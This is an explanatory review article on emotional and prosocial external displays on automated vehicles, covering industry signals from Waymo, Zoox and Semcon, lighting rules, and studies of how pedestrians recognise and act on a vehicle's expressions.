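# Prosocial and emotional signals on automated vehicles: effects on pedestrian trust, traffic climate and social acceptability

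## What are prosocial and emotional signals, and what are they meant to achieve?

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself without a human attending to the road. Some AVs, and many more research prototypes, have an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, screens, projections or sound to communicate with people outside. Most designers have used eHMIs to announce what the vehicle is about to do, usually stop. Fewer have given the vehicle a face, a pair of eyes or a line of polite text, so that it seems to smile, thank people, or look sad or afraid. They hope that pedestrians will feel safer around such a vehicle, trust it more and share the street with it more willingly.

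A twelve-second animation from the University of Sydney shows a simple emotional signal. A pedestrian is about to cross in front of an AV in a shared space, a street without kerbs, lanes or signals where walkers and vehicles mix at low speed. Both slow down and stop. The pedestrian waves the vehicle through, and the vehicle's eyes take on a happy expression that remains as it drives on. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Emotional Expressions by Autonomous Agents in Road-Sharing*, created this scene and three less friendly ones to find out how people interpret such expressions. The pedestrian has already settled who goes first by the time the happy eyes appear, so any benefit they have must come from something else.

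### What drivers and pedestrians exchange today

Road users communicate mostly through movement. Implicit communication is what others infer from how a vehicle moves, and *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) lists early slowing, creeping forward and stopping short as movements that road users read as purposeful. Explicit communication is a deliberate signal, such as a gesture, a light or a message, and it seems to be scarce on ordinary urban roads. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Fewer than 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. However, the speed limit at these sites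 was around 50 km/h, and the researchers expect more explicit communication on slower streets and in deadlocks, the conditions in which shared spaces differ most from ordinary roads.

Eye contact is harder to identify, and the same observers dropped it from their checklist after a pilot because they could not be certain when it had happened. Other researchers give it more weight. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with the driver, and another in which about 45% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who did not seek it and about 68% for one who did. Researchers still dispute whether pedestrians need any explicit signal to cross.

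Without a driver, pedestrians can still see how a vehicle moves, but they lose the driver's acknowledgement. Pedestrians who make eye contact with a driver assume that the driver has seen them, and an AV cannot reassure them in this way. If someone is sitting behind the wheel, that person's gaze may even mislead them. In earlier work by Habibovic's group, pedestrians found it stressful when the person behind the wheel was reading a newspaper. Pedestrians and drivers also exchange courtesies. *Investigating the Effects of Feedback Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Colley, Belz and Rukzio, 2021) notes that pedestrians thank drivers or wave them on, and that drivers often nod back. Losing the driver's signals is not entirely a loss, however, because people also use gestures and facial expressions to rebuke one another, as *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian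 Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) notes.

### Three kinds of message

It helps to separate what the vehicle will do, what its sensors have detected, and what attitude it displays towards other people. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, supply the vocabulary. They sort the behaviour of road users into seven types, three of which correspond to these messages:

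- Movement-signalling behaviour gives information about how a road user intends to move. Braking does this, and so does an intent display, an eHMI that shows, for example, that the vehicle will yield.
- Perception-signalling behaviour gives information about what a road user perceives. A driver's turned head does this, as does a light that comes on when an AV has detected a pedestrian.
- Appreciation-signalling behaviour shows whether a road user appreciates what another has done. A raised hand or a blink of the hazard lights can convey thanks. A rude gesture belongs here as well.

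Emotional displays and prosocial signals are distinct, though both belong mainly to appreciation-signalling. An emotional display is an eHMI that shows a feeling, usually through eyes or a face. A prosocial signal shows care or courtesy towards others, such as thanks, an apology or an offer to go first. The happy eyes in the Sydney animation are both emotional and prosocial. The words "thank you" on a windscreen are prosocial but show no feeling. In another Sydney scene, a pedestrian deliberately blocks the AV and its eyes turn angry, which is emotional but hardly prosocial. Prosocial conduct also does not need a display. Courtesy, apology and keeping to the rules were the common themes of a workshop on the subject held by researchers at the University of Oldenburg's *M1 Acceptance and Social Interaction of Humans with Automated Vehicles* project, and a vehicle can keep to the rules without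 displaying anything.

These types of signal overlap, because people infer what a vehicle will do and what it has perceived from the attitude it expresses. Markkula and colleagues allow for a single behaviour to be of several types at once. Semcon, a Swedish engineering company, used this overlap in its "Smiling Car" concept, in which a smile lights up on the front of the vehicle when it has detected a pedestrian and is going to yield, so the smile means that it is safe to cross. In the Sydney animation, the happy eyes appear just before the vehicle drives off. Someone who had learned the meaning of a smile from Semcon's car could mistake the Sydney vehicle's thanks for an invitation to step out.

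### What designers want from the signals

One aim of this work is to improve the pedestrian's experience. In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) argue that AVs tend to disturb the atmosphere of shared spaces, which planners create for people to linger in. The stated goal of a University of Sydney project on emotional displays is to make encounters more sociable and safer.

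The other hope is that people will treat the vehicle better. AVs avoid conflict, so they can lose out when the rules are loose and the people around them are inconsiderate. In *Please, Go Ahead!*, Sahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues therefore propose displays that elicit sympathy, so that human drivers will behave more prosocially towards AVs. The two hopes can diverge, because a display that reassures a pedestrian serves the pedestrian, while one that persuades someone else to give way serves the vehicle's passengers and operator.

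### Trust, perceived safety and acceptance

Studies of these signals measure several things that sound alike. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the vehicle when something is at stake. Colley and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They treat trust as a relationship that also depends on the situation and the person's disposition. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds what that reliability warrants. A display that raises trust is therefore beneficial only if trust was too low to begin with.

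Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, which can differ from how safe they are. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) defines it for pedestrians as how risky they believe it would be to cross in front of a fully automated vehicle, how safe they generally feel around one, and whether they would feel safer or less safe than with a human driver. In the virtual reality experiment of *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), autonomous trucks made crossing feel riskier, but pedestrians who felt more threatened tended to time their crossing more cautiously and so kept a larger safety margin.

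Trust can also lead people to cross closer to moving trucks. *Wait or cross?* (2026), which studied crossing between automated trucks that drive in a line, found that people with more trust in the trucks' safety accepted shorter gaps because they perceived less risk. Trust and perceived safety are therefore distinct, but trust can increase perceived safety, and together they can lead people to take shorter gaps.

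Acceptance also means different things for passengers and pedestrians. The usual theory, the Technology Acceptance Model, predicts whether people will use a technology from how useful and easy to use they think it is. That suits an AV's passengers, but a pedestrian is not using the vehicle and may never have wanted it there. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) makes this point about robots in public places and draws on "existence acceptance", a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence in a space they share. Social acceptability is a slightly wider idea. It is how far people, including bystanders who never chose the technology, find its presence and behaviour appropriate in public. Passengers might accept a vehicle that flashes angry eyes at pedestrians, but the pedestrians might not.

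### Traffic climate

"Traffic climate" has a technical meaning in traffic psychology. Özkan and Lajunen defined it in 2011 as road users' attitudes to, and perceptions of, the traffic in some context, such as a country, at a given time. Their Traffic Climate Scale measures it. In the short version, people rate how well each of 16 items, most of them adjectives, describes the traffic they meet every day, from 1 ("does not describe at all") to 6 ("describes completely"). The answers group into three factors:

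- External affective demands: how emotionally taxing the traffic is, for instance how stressful or aggressive.
- Functionality: how safe and well planned the traffic system seems.
- Internal requirements: how much skill, vigilance and alertness people need to take part in it.

Öztürk, Madigan and colleagues (2025), in *Using a traffic climate scale to understand drivers' perceptions*, gave the scale to 7,896 people in eight countries and found the same three factors in each. Respondents in Greece described their traffic as highly demanding and not very functional, while those in Japan and Sweden described theirs as less demanding and more functional. All respondents held a driving licence, so the results reflect drivers' views rather than pedestrians'.

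Earlier studies that Öztürk and colleagues review link a better traffic climate with more prosocial driving. Courtesy may improve the climate, as designers of courteous AVs hope, but it is equally possible that people drive more courteously where traffic is already calm, or that good roads and enforcement produce both.

AV researchers use "traffic climate" more loosely. Wang and colleagues (2026) sum up earlier work by saying that displays which convey care for pedestrians could improve the "traffic climate". Here the phrase refers to something much closer to the atmosphere of an encounter. Both uses describe road users' sense of how traffic feels and how people in it treat one another, but on very different scales, so a pleasant minute in a headset with one polite vehicle does not amount to a change in the traffic climate of a country such as Greece.

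### From a pair of eyes to the mood of a street

A signal can improve the traffic climate only if several steps succeed in order. Pedestrians must notice the signal and interpret it as the designer intended. That interpretation must change their view of the vehicle, and the new view must change how they act. Enough of these encounters must then change how the street feels to the people in it. Each step needs its own evidence, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

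Pedestrians have to notice a signal for it to work. Lee and colleagues found that 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, which is encouraging, but someone judging its speed may not have looked at its eyes. Some signals also require the vehicle to detect what the pedestrian does. For example, it can reply happily to a wave only if its system recognises the wave. When Colley and colleagues had 20 people gesture to a simulated AV, the depth camera recognised 133 of 200 gestures, and the experimenter triggered the other 67 by hand.

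Designers also can't assume that people will read the signal correctly. Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 106 people online a scene in which an AV with sad eyes waits for two pedestrians to clear a narrow path, and only 60% chose sadness as the emotion. If the display changed how the other 40% felt about the vehicle, it did not do so in the way its designers intended.

Pedestrians may find a vehicle charming and still cross exactly as before. If they do cross sooner, the cause may be the vehicle's braking rather than its display, and researchers can separate the two only by comparing vehicles that move identically with and without the display. The last step, from single encounters to the wider traffic climate, is the hardest to test because it involves many people over a long time, including some who never saw a display but met someone who had.

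### How researchers test the signals

Online video is the cheapest method. It reaches many people quickly, shows every participant the same thing, and works well for asking people what a display means or whether they like it. It cannot show what they would do with a vehicle coming towards them.

In virtual reality, participants can turn their heads and walk at a simulated kerb, and researchers can record when they set off without putting anyone in danger. Movement is not always realistic, as Colley and colleagues had so little floor space that they multiplied each participant's horizontal movement by 1.7. Results can also differ between virtual reality and online studies. Wang and colleagues (2024) showed their scenes to 24 people in virtual reality as well as to the online group, and 92% of the headset group recognised the sad eyes, compared with 60% of the online group. Immersion may explain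 the difference, but the groups also differed in age and recruitment. The online participants were paid crowd workers with an average age of 39, while the headset participants had an average age of 27 and were recruited through flyers and social networks.

In a Wizard of Oz study, participants encounter a real car on a real road or in a car park and believe it drives itself, but a hidden person is driving. Habibovic and colleagues used this approach with nine pedestrians at a zebra crossing and 24 in a parking lot. Such small samples are typical because the method is expensive. Participants also usually know that they are in an experiment, and researchers will not let the car fail dangerously.

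Field observation records how people behave without instructions from an experimenter. It is therefore the best check on whether laboratory findings hold on the street, but it is poorly suited to explaining why people behave as they do. Observers can count the pedestrians who stop, but they can't see who felt safe. Without a comparison vehicle, they also can't tell whether a display made any difference.

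Whatever method a study uses, its findings depend heavily on what participants are asked. Colley and colleagues reviewed 15 eHMI user studies from the decade to 2020 and found no agreed set of measures. In eight of them, participants were asked only about the communication, such as whether it was clear or pleasant, and not about the vehicle itself.

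## What do automated vehicles on the road show pedestrians today?

Between 2016 and 2018, companies built vehicles with smiles and eyes, hoping to win pedestrians' trust. The driverless taxis that later went into service use icons, letters, coloured lights and recorded speech instead. In San Francisco, for example, a pedestrian may see two initials or a small icon on a taxi's roof.

### Smiles, eyes and bars of light

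The idea of eyes on a car is older than those prototypes. Google's patent *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), filed in 2013, describes a self-driving car that decides how to respond to a pedestrian and then announces its response with a sign, lights, a speaker or a physical signalling device. Patents from the same project, which later became the driverless-taxi company Waymo, also proposed robotic eyes and a robotic hand for gestures, according to Types Digital's *How will driverless cars 'talk' to pedestrians?* (2023), a repost of an article from The Verge. The eyes were meant to show that the vehicle had detected someone, so they signalled perception rather than feeling.

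Semcon presented its Smiling Car in September 2016. I-Connect007 reported that in a survey by Semcon and the research company Inizio, eight in ten pedestrians said they seek eye contact with the driver when they cross, and 47% of respondents did not trust self-driving cars. Semcon's *The Smiling Car* describes the smile as a message "readily understood by everyone" and as a signal that the car will stop. In *The autonomous car that smiles at pedestrians*, however, Tromans (2016) described a smile that appears once the car has stopped at a crossing. Pedestrians who rely on the smile have to trust the car to brake if it smiles while moving, but only to stay put if it smiles after stopping.

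Semcon also wanted the car to use cameras or lidar (laser sensing) to read a pedestrian's gaze and immediately return a smile. It recommended adding a sound because electric cars are quiet. Ten years later, the company still presents the car as a concept and a first step towards a global standard.

Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it had fitted large "virtual eyes" to driverless pods made by Aurrigo, a firm in Coventry, and was running them on a mock street there. The eyes turned towards a waiting pedestrian to signal that the pod had detected them and would avoid them. Engineers recorded each person's trust before and after this "eye contact". More than 500 people took part in the wider study, but the announcement gave no results. A before-and-after comparison would also make it hard to tell whether any change in trust came from the eyes or from getting used to the pod.

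Within five months, the same trial programme moved on to projections. The pods in Jaguar Land Rover (2019) cast a row of bars onto the road ahead. The gaps between the bars narrowed as the pod braked and widened as it accelerated, and the bars fanned left or right before a turn. This time engineers compared trust with and without the projections, which is a better test, but the company again announced the trial without its results. It mentioned the eyes only as something it had tried the year before. The switch may mean that the eyes performed badly, or just that the company had always planned to test several ideas. University researchers have since run their own experiments with robotic eyes.

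Other companies of the period preferred lights and words. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that Ford's test vehicles had a blinking screen above the windscreen and that the start-up Drive.ai ran vans in Dallas with English text on their sides. Drive.ai's signs also used emoji-like pictures. MIT Technology Review's *New Self-Driving Car Tells Pedestrians When It’s Safe to Cross the Street* reported that the company had earlier planned a roof display that might tell pedestrians when it was safe to cross. Uber had the most extensive signals, with flashing lights on its cars' mirrors, doors and roof. Drive.ai has since closed and Uber has given up building its own self-driving cars, which ended their displays regardless of how well they worked.

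### Waymo's roof display

In 2018, Waymo had no special signals of intent and was concentrating on preparing its software for unpredictable pedestrians, as Axios noted at the time. It later added a display for riders. Waymo (2020) describes moving LEDs on the sensor dome that let riders identify their own car by day or night. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained in a talk that riders needed this because five identical Waymos might be waiting outside one department store near Phoenix (Institute of Design, *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*, 2025).

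Waymo added messages for other road users in 2023. In May, its *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) introduced icons of a rider getting in or out, mainly to warn that a door might open. Opening doors are a serious danger to cyclists, and the company cited San Francisco's transport agency, which ranks them as the second most common cause of collisions with injury or death. In October, Waymo added two messages about yielding. Pedestrians in front of the car see shifting grey and white rectangles, and drivers behind it see a yellow pedestrian symbol that shows why the car has stopped.

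Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's transport regulator in January, describes the current set of display signals. The company was then providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week. The display can show Waymo's "W" logo, or two letters in a colour the rider chooses. A boarding icon faces the rear while the car waits for its rider, and an exit icon shows on all four sides as the rider gets out. The display also has a pedestrian-yielding icon.

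Powell told the Institute of Design audience that Waymo's cars convey intent mainly through motion rather than the display. For example, they edge forward at a four-way stop to show that they are about to take their turn. The yielding signal is for situations where motion isn't enough. When Waymo asked pedestrians in San Francisco to rate their encounters, they were unsure what a car would do when it had stopped or was coming to a stop, and they stood at the kerb wondering whether it had detected them. The signal therefore appears at stop signs, where a car is already waiting, and not at traffic lights.

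The company's own staff have explained the signal in different ways. In 2023 Orlee Smith, a senior product manager, said that the hardest part was to avoid seeming to tell other people what to do. The icon was meant to show only that the car was yielding. Two years later Powell said it meant "we see you" and "it's okay to cross", and the second comes close to the permission that Smith wanted to avoid. The car cannot guarantee that a driver in the next lane will also yield. Powell acknowledged that people often cannot tell whether such a signal describes the car's plan or gives them an instruction.

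Smith also expected people to need practice. "This is going to be a learned signal," she said in the article that Types Digital reposted. Semcon instead expected people to understand a smile without learning it. The smile's advantage looks smaller given the online test from Sydney, in which four in ten participants failed to recognise a sad pair of eyes. A smile may be easier to recognise than sadness, but pedestrians still have to work out what it implies about the car's braking.

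Waymo's most courteous prosocial signals on public streets are recorded messages. If a car gets stuck, staff can play messages through its outside speakers, and the car can play some automatically. One politely asks people to back up because the car needs more room. Another explains that the car cannot move and that help is coming, and ends with "Thank you for your patience." Waymo also uses much less friendly recordings to warn people against unsafe behaviour, such as an order to stop because the authorities are on their way. Riders can sound the horon from the app to find their car, but Waymo limits how often to spare bystanders the noise.

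A friendly recording can still strike people as odd. Amy Kurzweil, a cartoonist at *The New Yorker*, told Michigan Public (2024) that the voice inside Waymo's cars had "this kind of inhuman friendliness". The message was for passengers, who, unlike pedestrians, had chosen to use the car.

### Zoox, Tesla and turquoise lamps

Zoox designed its taxi from scratch without a steering wheel. Its front and rear look identical, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), so pedestrians cannot tell from its shape alone which way it will set off. Slides that Zoox showed at a lighting workshop, published by Driving Vision News (2023), combined a built-in display with directional speakers. In one scenario, the vehicle merges into a bike lane and signals that it will yield to pedestrians or cyclists. The slides also included a proposal to let pedestrians talk to the vehicle. A later safety guide from Zoox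 (2025) describes recorded messages for the outside speakers, some of which give information and others instructions. Zoox used feedback from riders when it revised the vehicle's exterior communication in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026), although riders see the vehicle from outside only briefly and already know that it has come for them.

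Tesla's Cybercab helps riders identify their car by showing a colour on its front light strip that matches one in the rider's app, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Cybercab车头RGB灯带可显示不同颜色，避免乘客上错车* (2026), a Chinese news report published shortly before the planned public launch in Austin. The report notes that colour-blind riders will need another method. Passers-by cannot use the colour, since only the rider knows which one to look for.

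Some car makers favour a lamp that shows only that a car is driving itself. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for its cars, which light up while the automated system is in control. Other road users and the police can then tell why the person behind the wheel may be doing something else, such as watching a film. The lamps do not show what the car is about to do or whether it has detected anyone.

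### Who the messages are for

The displays on the vehicles described here seldom express emotion, and it is only partly true that they mostly identify a car to its rider.

| Signal | Audience | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: initials and colour | Rider | Identity |
| Waymo: boarding icon, facing the rear | Drivers and cyclists behind | Reason for stopping |
| Waymo: exit icon, on all sides | Everyone nearby | A rider is getting out |
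| Waymo: yielding signal, facing forward | Pedestrians | Intent and perception |
| Waymo: yielding symbol, facing the rear | Drivers behind | Reason for stopping |
| Waymo: recorded speech | People around a stuck car | Intent, requests, warnings, thanks |
| Zoox: display and directional sound (2023 design) | Pedestrians and cyclists | Intent to yield |
| Tesla Cybercab: coloured light strip | Rider | Identity |
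| Mercedes-Benz: turquoise lamps | Other road users and police | The car is driving itself |

Waymo's first external messages helped riders identify their car, which is also the main purpose of the Cybercab's light strip. Most types of message Waymo now displays are for people outside the car who have not hired it, but pedestrians may not see these most often. A pedestrian walking past a row of cars at a shopping centre could see a dozen sets of riders' initials before seeing one yielding signal.

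Attitude appears in the table only as spoken thanks and polite requests. Waymo sometimes gives its cars a mood in other ways. *Waymos Dressing Up For Halloween As Pumpkins* (Schwartz, October 2026) shows one in a scary pumpkin outfit. The costume is decoration rather than an emotional display as researchers use the term, because it stays the same whatever a pedestrian does.

### What the rules allow

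A common language for these signals has been an aim since the Smiling Car. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TR 23049:2018, a non-binding technical report on the ergonomics of visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users. Smith said in 2023 that Waymo would support common light patterns, sounds and symbols across the industry. Argo AI, a developer that has since closed, urged its rivals to adopt its guidelines for driving near cyclists. Without agreement, pedestrians might have to learn each company's symbols separately.

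Vehicle-lighting law is binding, but most of it was written with human drivers in mind. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108 sets out the lamps that a car must have and forbids extra equipment that impairs their effectiveness. It does not single out faces or text, but a bright animated face beside a turn signal could break this rule. UN Regulation No. 48, which European countries apply, specifies lamps by function, colour and position, which makes it hard to apply to a screen that keeps changing its picture. Colour is sensitive everywhere because drivers already attach meanings to red, amber and blue. Turquoise avoids those meanings, but Mercedes-Benz still needed permission state by state to use it.

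US regulators have also dealt with unusual vehicles case by case. In July 2022, Zoox announced that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every federal safety standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined that claim and says it closed its inquiry after granting an exemption for demonstration purposes. Zoox began charging riders in Las Vegas in August 2026. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) noted at the time that the country has no federal performance standards for AVs, so developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough.

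### How passers-by respond

Waymo has studied pedestrians' reactions since 2019, and it tested several signals on the roof of its office before choosing one. It wanted one that people could read easily, learn quickly and take in at a glance. Powell told the Institute of Design audience that Waymo now collects examples from the street to see how the yielding signal affects behaviour. He gave no figures and said that Waymo had by no means solved the problem.

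Pedestrians might step out sooner because of the icon, or because they have encountered Waymo's cars before and know the cars will wait. Waymo could find out which by switching the icon on for some stops and off for others, then comparing how long people hesitate. Its cars stop for pedestrians often enough to make this comparison possible.

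## Can pedestrians tell what emotion a vehicle is showing?

Pedestrians can usually recognise happiness and anger on a vehicle, at least in animations, but they do worse with sadness and fear. Even those who name the emotion correctly may not know how to respond, because they want to know whether the vehicle will stop and can't be sure of that from the emotion.

### How designers put an emotion on a vehicle

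Most designers start from the six "basic emotions" of the psychologist Paul Ekman: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise the facial expressions for these emotions. Other psychologists dispute this, but the idea appeals to designers because strangers on the street must be able to understand a vehicle's signals. Not all six emotions make sense on a vehicle. Disgust, for example, has no obvious use.

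Some prototypes turn the headlights into eyes, while Semcon's Smiling Car has only a mouth, on the front bumper. The mouth is a straight line until the car starts to slow down for a pedestrian, according to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026).

Other designers put a whole person on the windscreen, where pedestrians already look for a driver. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* describes "Alfy", a see-through bus driver with a cap and a male voice. Alfy smiles both when it is safe to cross and when the vehicle is still slowing for someone. Pedestrians have to tell the two apart by Alfy's clothes and gestures. Green clothes and open arms mean it is safe to cross, while blue clothes and a raised hand mean the vehicle is still slowing.

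Designers can also try to convey emotion without a face, using the colour or pulse speed of a light, a sound, or the vehicle's own movement. In *TailCue*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2025) fitted a car and a delivery robot with a robotic tail that had a set of movements for each of Ekman's emotions. A high, fast, wide wag stood for happiness, and a slow droop for sadness. The 21 people who watched videos of the tail did not consistently recognise the intended emotions. Animal behaviour may be a poor basis for such signals, since even researchers can disagree about what it means. For example, some interpret a cat's rapidly flicking tail as a sign of anxiety and others as a sign that the cat is about to attack.

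### What smaller robots suggest

Researchers have much more experience with emotional robots than with emotional cars. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* (Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch, 2021) reviews 25 articles from 2011 to 2021 on robots that do not look human, such as drones, voice assistants and small theatre robots. Nineteen articles used separate emotions like Ekman's, nine placed emotions on scales, and some did both. The scales were usually valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Some articles added dominance, which helps to separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant but an angry person seems to be in control and a frightened one does not.

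The robots expressed these emotions through several channels, and people read some combinations more easily than others.

| Channel | Articles (of 25) | How people tended to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 22 | Fast: excitement or anger. Slow or backing away: sadness or fear |
| Sound | 8 | Falling pitch or slow tempo: sadness |
| Coloured light | 7 | Bright and quickly changing: joy |
| Face or eyes | 4 | On a drone, happiness and sadness were clear, but fear and disgust were not |

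Four articles also used touch, which is no help to someone on the other side of the road.

Happiness was among the best-recognised emotions in six articles. Sadness was among the best-recognised in four and the worst in three others, so how well people recognise it seems to depend heavily on the design and the setting. Combining channels for showing emotion made people more accurate and more confident, which supports designs like Alfy, which has a voice, a face and coloured clothes.

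The rest of the robot findings are harder to apply to cars. Movement is the most popular channel for robots, but pedestrians already use a car's movement to judge whether it is going to stop. A small robot can jerk forward to look angry without worrying anyone, but a car that did this would be driving at people. Colour has a similar problem, since robot designers tend to use red for anger and blue for sadness, and both colours already have other meanings on the road. This leaves the face as the most promising channel for a car, although it was one of the least tested on the robots.

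Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch also advise designers to show negative emotions only when people can see the reason for them. When a robot looked unhappy for no apparent reason, people made up an explanation, took the emotion for a positive one, or worried about their own safety. Most of the reviewed robots had no scenario, and only 12 of the articles measured how often people recognised the emotion.

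### Four scenes with four emotions

In the most thorough test on a car so far, each emotion does have a cause. Besides the happy, sad and angry scenes already described, Wang and colleagues (2024) animated a scene in which a skateboarder rushes out from the side, the vehicle brakes, and its eyes show fear.

The researchers intended sadness as a polite plea to get past and anger as a firmer response to provocation, based on how people handle conflicts with one another. They intended fear to suggest that the vehicle had been startled and was alert.

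The 106 online participants and 24 in virtual reality each watched all four scenes, in varying order. After each scene, they described it, chose the vehicle's emotion from Ekman's six, then explained their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Scene | Intended emotion | Online | Virtual reality | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
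| Pedestrian waves the vehicle through | Happiness | 100% | 96% | Surprise (one person) |
| Chatting pedestrians hold it up | Sadness | 60% | 92% | Surprise, disgust or anger |
| Pedestrian blocks it on purpose | Anger | 92% | 96% | Varied |
| Skateboarder rushes out | Fear | 75% | 67% | Surprise |

Every figure is far above chance. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant only for sadness. Fear recognition was lower with the headset, but that gap could easily be luck, since 67% of 24 people is just 16 people.

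Most people who failed to recognize the vehicle's fear called it surprise, not sadness. Surprise was a sensible answer, since a skateboarder had just shot out in front of the vehicle. Wang and colleagues point out that people find sadness and fear hard to tell apart because the two use similar facial muscles, but that cannot be the main explanation for these errors.

People who misread the vehicle's emotion usually did not realize it. Online participants who misread fear rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read it correctly. On a real street, a pedestrian who made the same mistake would probably not feel enough doubt to hesitate.

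### How much did the eyes contribute?

Each emotion appeared in only one scene, so participants could have worked out the emotion from the story. The questionnaire may have encouraged this, since its first item asked them to describe what had happened. Most people would expect a driver to be angry with someone who deliberately stood in the way, and they might think a vehicle was angry in that situation even if it had no eyes. One participant said of the anger scene that "part of it is just me bringing my own assumptions."

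Of the 42 online participants who failed to recognise sadness, 18 chose the emotion they thought suited the situation. Another 17 misread the drawing of the eyes, and most of the rest misunderstood the vehicle's intent. The vehicle's movement also influenced people, and 46% of the online group mentioned it when explaining the emotion in the skateboarder scene.

Earlier robot studies give more reason for caution. In one that Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch reviewed, people recognised emotions far better when the robot showed them in a fitting context. In another, a robot drove around a university campus, and people generally thought it was happy whatever emotion it displayed, apparently because the campus was peaceful and the robot's lights were bright.

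The eyes did contribute something, however. The best evidence is the sadness scene, which had the lowest online score. The vehicle was stuck behind two people chatting, a situation that suits annoyance as well as sadness. Sixty per cent of the online group still chose sadness, which is hard to explain unless the eyes looked sad.

Happiness was the only clearly positive option on the list, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so participants could choose it just by seeing that the eyes looked pleasant. Its perfect score therefore shows that people can tell a pleasant expression from an unpleasant one, but not that they can tell happiness from relief or amusement. The 92% score for anger is arguably the stronger result, because the list included three other negative emotions.

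The study also had no comparison vehicle without a display. To separate the effect of the eyes from that of the scene, researchers could pair every expression with every scene and add a vehicle with blank eyes, which would take 20 animations. If most people called the blocked vehicle angry even when its eyes were blank, the angry eyes would add little.

Pedestrians on a real street also know the situation, so it's reasonable to let participants use it when measuring whether people would understand the vehicle. The resulting recognition rates are weaker evidence that the display is useful, since a pedestrian who can already guess the emotion from the situation gains little from seeing it displayed.

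Emotions would also be harder to recognise on the street. The participants were watching other people deal with the vehicle, and the eyes held each expression for five to eight seconds. Wang and colleagues concede that animations this long could delay traffic and that pedestrians might lose interest.

### What people took the emotions to mean

The same participants explained what they thought the vehicle was trying to achieve. Although nobody had told them the intended meaning of the happy eyes, 46% of each group mentioned that the vehicle was returning the pedestrian's kindness, and some compared it to saying "thank you".

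Participants mostly interpreted the negative emotions as attempts to change someone's behaviour. They saw the sad eyes as a "gentle way to ask for help" and the angry eyes as a warning to stop being annoying and make way. Several did not think the vehicle had feelings, and thought it was displaying an attitude to get what it wanted.

People also inferred from the expressions what the vehicle had noticed. They took the fearful eyes to mean that it had recognised a danger, and one participant thought it was worried that the skateboarder might get hurt. The anger suggested to them that it knew someone was blocking it deliberately. A plain light could convey the same awareness with less risk of confusion.

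Most of the complaints came from the virtual reality group. Some participants doubted that pedestrians would care about a vehicle's emotions or have time to look at its screen. Others found the display "too much" or thought it made the vehicle look less professional, and said that sad eyes should not make people feel blamed. Two pointed out that anyone taunting the vehicle might enjoy getting a reaction.

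Participants' most practical complaint was that an emotion gives pedestrians no instruction. They wanted the vehicle to also display a message telling pedestrians what to do, so that they would actually get out of the way. This conflicts with the principle behind Waymo's yielding icon, that a vehicle should not give orders. Designers of eHMIs widely accept this principle, partly because a company could be liable if a pedestrian followed an order and got hurt. Emotional displays comply with it because they lack the instructions participants wanted.

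### From an emotion to a decision to cross

The Sydney participants did not have to make any decisions, but Rouchitsas and Alm (2022) asked people what they would do. Their study, *Ghost on the Windshield*, tested whether pedestrians could infer a vehicle's intention from the face of a virtual driver on its windscreen. Thirty people, most of them engineers or people with a technical education, stood in front of a monitor at a Swedish university and watched short clips of a life-sized virtual head.

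In each clip, a male or female head made one expression and returned to neutral within about a second and a half. It could smile, look angry or surprised, nod, shake its head, puff out its cheeks or stay neutral. Participants imagined they were about to cross a one-way street as an AV with this face on its windscreen approached, then clicked "Cross" or "Not cross". Each person did this 280 times, and nobody told them what the expressions meant.

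The researchers had decided beforehand that a smile or a nod meant that the vehicle was yielding, so "Cross" was correct. For everything else, the correct answer was "Not cross". They counted an expression as effective if participants chose correctly at least 85% of the time. These are the results when the head looked straight at the participant:

| Expression | Correct answer | Correct choices |
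|---|---|---|
| Nod | Cross | 96% |
| Smile | Cross | 76% |
| Head shake | Not cross | Over 99% |
| Surprised face | Not cross | Over 99% |
| Angry face | Not cross | 96% |
| Puffed cheeks | Not cross | 87% |
| Neutral face | Not cross | 82% |

Participants had trouble inferring the vehicle's intention from a smile, the best-known idea in this field. They almost certainly recognised the smile itself, since a different group of 15 people identified it more than 99% of the time in a preliminary study. Rouchitsas and Alm suggest that a person can smile to be friendly without giving way, whereas a nod usually means that the two sides have agreed. Someone who is unsure will stay on the kerb, because a wrong guess could be fatal and waiting takes only a few seconds.

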